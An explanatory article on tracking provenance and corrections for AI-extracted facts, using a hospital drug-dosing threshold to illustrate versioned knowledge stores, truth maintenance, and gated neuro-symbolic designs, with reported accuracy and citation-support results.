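The second row names the formula because laboratories report more than one estimate of kidney function, and a threshold for one may not suit another. Running the rule on the test patients would show whether it wrongly treats a clearance of exactly 30 as too low.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a vocabulary for such records. An entity is a thing such as a document or a piece of data, here edition 7 of the label or the stored threshold. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as the pharmacist's check. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, here the pharmacist. PROV also names the links between entities, activities and agents. The check "used" the label, the approved entry "was generated by" the check, and it "was revision of" the entry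 that gave 50. Because these names are standard, software from different suppliers can trace a dose back to the label. None of the links means "is correct", so the record of a wrong value can still be complete.

### Records with versions

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, build part of this record into the store itself. Each of their Knowledge Objects holds a subject, a predicate (the name of the attribute) and a value. It also holds the source, the time of extraction, a confidence score, a version number and a pointer to the previous version. The software calculates the record's address from the subject and predicate:

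id = hash(subject, predicate)

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and always gives the same code for the same text. Tarvoxil's new threshold therefore goes to the same address as the old one, and the store can archive the old threshold as an earlier version. Ordinary passage retrieval, however, can return both the old label and the new one.

In one test, the team stored 100 facts and changed ten at random. In each of five trials, all ten returned the new value and the other 90 kept theirs. Any working database should pass this test. By comparison, a simplified neural memory that adds all its facts into one shared matrix returned none of the new values and kept only 1.1% of the others.

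Finding a record from a question in ordinary language was much harder. With 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, a search by meaning ranked the right fact first for 45.7% of questions and in the top ten for 87.8%. When the store held the original sentences instead of structured facts, the search ranked the right one first for only 4.1% of questions. Similar facts are hard to tell apart by meaning. In a store of 10,000 measurements of different wines, the search found the right one 28% of the time, while a lookup by exact address always succeeded. This is another reason for a dosing table to match drug names exactly.

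An exact address works only if everyone uses the same names. Zahn and colleagues gave three models ten plain statements to turn into structured facts, each in a separate request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the expected predicate for 70% of them, GPT-5.2 for 60% and GPT-4o-mini for 50%. For example, Claude wrote "was_born_in" where the store expected "birth_place", so a later lookup would not find the fact. The sample was tiny, and the team did not use the structured output modes that can restrict a model's choice of predicate. They propose a fixed list of permitted predicates, which a hospital could draw up in advance for drug labels.

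The design has two gaps for the hospital. Its timestamp marks when the software extracted a fact, so a label that takes effect next month could replace the current threshold today. The record also doesn't list the results already calculated from the value.

### Carrying a correction through

Those results matter when a value turns out to be wrong. Suppose the pharmacist discovers after three weeks that the threshold was 13 and changes it to 30. The 80-year-old patient with a clearance of 28.3 has been on the full dose in the meantime.

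| Existing result | Does it depend on the threshold? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Her clearance of 28.3 mL/min | No | Nothing |
| The decision to give the full dose | Yes | Software applies the table again and gets half the dose |
| Her standing order at the pharmacy | Yes, through the decision | Software holds it until someone approves a new one |
| The letter to her family doctor | Yes, through the decision | A person sends a correction |
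| The doses she has taken | Yes, through the order | A doctor examines her |

Jon Doyle addressed the general problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) with a program that stored each belief together with the reasons for it. When a belief lost one reason, the program looked for another that still held. If there was none, it withdrew the belief and reviewed everything that depended on it. A reason could also require that some other belief be absent. An example is "Half the dose, because nothing indicates that the patient is on dialysis", so a new entry about dialysis has to trigger a review just as a deleted entry would.

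How far back to recheck results depends on why the value changed. If the manufacturer revised the threshold on 1 September, the doses calculated in August were right under the old label, and the hospital has to recheck only patients who still take the drug. If the entry was wrong from the start, every result that used it is suspect. Practices that used TPP's faulty QRISK2 software could have separated the suspect scores from the sound ones if they had had a record of who or what filled in each field.

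*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to systems built on language models. Its design stores each derived result with a certificate that lists every source entry the result depends on, directly or through intermediate results. If someone withdraws an entry, the software deletes every stored result whose certificate lists it, then rechecks the rest. The paper proves that this removes all stored results that depend on the entry, but its experiments do not test this. The deletion covers only the system's own store, so it would not reach the letter to the family doctor.

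The rules in this design are simpler than Doyle's, because a new fact can add conclusions but never cancel one. A rule with an exception for dialysis patients would therefore need an explicit entry that the patient is not on dialysis before it could apply.

### What a model may write

CPUNeSy also controls what the model can put into the store in the first place. In the dosing case, the full design would work as follows:

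1. The model reads the notes and proposes facts, together with the evidence for each.
2. A gate rejects any fact that has the wrong type, lacks support in its source or is not on a list of permitted kinds.
3. The list excludes everything that a rule can conclude. The model may write "weight: 60 kg", but only a rule can produce "half the dose".
4. Ordinary software applies the rules and releases an answer only if every step leads back to admitted facts.
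5. If two separate readings of the notes disagree, the system gives no answer.

Without the third step, the model could enter its own guess about the dose as a fact, and the software would then derive the same guess as its conclusion. Li and colleagues tested the barrier by adding the desired conclusion to the facts of 120 legal cases in which it was false. The barrier rejected all 120 additions, which is the expected result for a check against a fixed list. The test used stored data, and in the original runs the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to keep to the list.

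Most of the gain in accuracy came from the software that applies the rules. A model called K3 answered 240 questions about Chinese contract law, each needing two to four steps. It scored 84.6% alone, 87.9% with the relevant texts, and 98.8% with the rule software and a single reading. The full design scored 97.1% because it withheld seven answers. It got none of the other 233 wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.3%.

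These results depended on the model. With DeepSeek's chat model or Qwen2.5-72B in place of K3, the full design scored 7.9 points below the better of the two ordinary methods. These models more often made the same mistake in both readings.

The gate also leaves some errors in extraction unresolved, and they differ by task:

| Task | What the system checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
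| Legal questions | The facts are of permitted kinds, and both readings lead to the same answer | A permitted fact that misdescribes the case |
| Contracts | The facts fit a schema, and a model rechecks them against the contract | A misreading that the rechecking model shares |
| Medical calculations | The fields, types and units are right, and the readings agree | A plausible value that the model misread |
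| Mathematics | The proposed theorems belong to a recorded proof library | The wrong theorem, or a gap in the library's record |

In the medical results, all 55 calculator programs gave the right answer when they received the right inputs. The system withheld 242 of the 1,100 answers with the model Seed 2.0 Lite and 367 with DeepSeek. Even so, 7.1% of the answers it released with Seed 2.0 Lite and 4.8% with DeepSeek were wrong because of misread notes.

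### A source attached and a source that supports

An answer can cite a real source that does not support it. Code can confirm that edition 7 of the label is current and contains the words "below 30". But those words might appear twice, once in the instruction to halve the dose and once in a warning about another drug. Someone or something has to read both passages to tell which one justifies the threshold.

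In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven language models answer 800 medical questions and cite sources for their statements. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Another language model checked the citations, and doctors' assessments backed up its results. Newer models may cite better.

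*CPUNeSy* sets a stricter standard in its contract test, where the system had to decide whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement. The system certified an answer only if two readings agreed and a model had rechecked the contributing facts against the contract. Even so, 12.8% of the certified answers were wrong with Seed and 12.0% with DeepSeek. A certificate therefore shows that an answer follows from the facts the system used, but those facts may still misrepresent the contract.

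### Turning documents into rules

A rule can also lose part of what a document means. In one of the legal cases, Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a contract within thirty days, and Chen then refuses "without cause". The model recorded the refusal but left out "without cause". From the refusal and three other facts, the rules correctly derived that Zhou may claim damages. But the rules would give the same result for someone who refused for a good reason, if the model recorded the same facts.

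Such choices are common. Li and colleagues turned 200 articles of contract law into 503 rules and other entries, and 110 of the kinds of fact those entries use require someone to interpret the text. Someone would also have to interpret "use with caution in frail patients" on a drug label.

Code catches errors of form, such as a missing unit or a gap in a decision table. It can't detect a wrong but plausible number. A second reading by a model, or a recheck against the source, catches some of these errors but also withholds correct answers:

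| Added check | Model | Wrong answers before and after | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading, medical calculations | Seed | 103 → 61 | 866 → 797 |
| | DeepSeek | 88 → 35 | 824 → 698 |
| Recheck against the source, contracts | Seed | 128 → 120 | 858 → 844 |
| | DeepSeek | 252 → 189 | 1,533 → 1,482 |

The recheck stopped a quarter of DeepSeek's remaining wrong answers but only 6% of Seed's. It withheld 114 of DeepSeek's answers, 63 of which were wrong. Before counting the extra computation, the recheck is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times (114 ÷ 63) as much harm as a withheld one, as a wrong dose surely does.

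More readings can't remove a mistake that they all share. Let β be the share of questions on which the readings tend to make the same mistake. On the other questions, suppose each reading is right with a probability of at least ½ + δ, independently of the rest. If k readings vote and the majority decides, then

share of wrong answers ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

The last term shrinks as k grows, but β stays the same. If β is 3% and each reading is right at least 80% of the time on the other questions, 25 readings keep the error rate below about 4.1%. With many more readings, the rate settles near 3%.

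People can catch a misreading that models share, but neither Li and colleagues nor Zahn and colleagues measured how many errors a human checker would find. In the legal test, 72 of the model's 1,804 proposed facts did not match the answer key word for word, and only a human reviewer could tell which of those were wrong.

A pharmacist who sees the model's draft first may also approve it too readily. For values that could harm a patient if wrong, such as thresholds and maximum doses, the pharmacist could instead enter the number from the label without seeing the draft, and code could compare the two. This takes about as long as entering the value without a model, so the hospital would save little work on these entries.

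The store also needs a way to detect label changes. Every night, software can compare the fingerprint of the manufacturer's current file with the one in the provenance record. If they differ, it can mark all entries from that label as unconfirmed and alert the pharmacist responsible for them. Many revisions will change only an address or a typeface, so a language model could put the likely dosing changes at the top of the pharmacist's list. The model should not approve the other revisions by itself, because if it missed a changed threshold, the old value would stay in the table with a new confirmation date.
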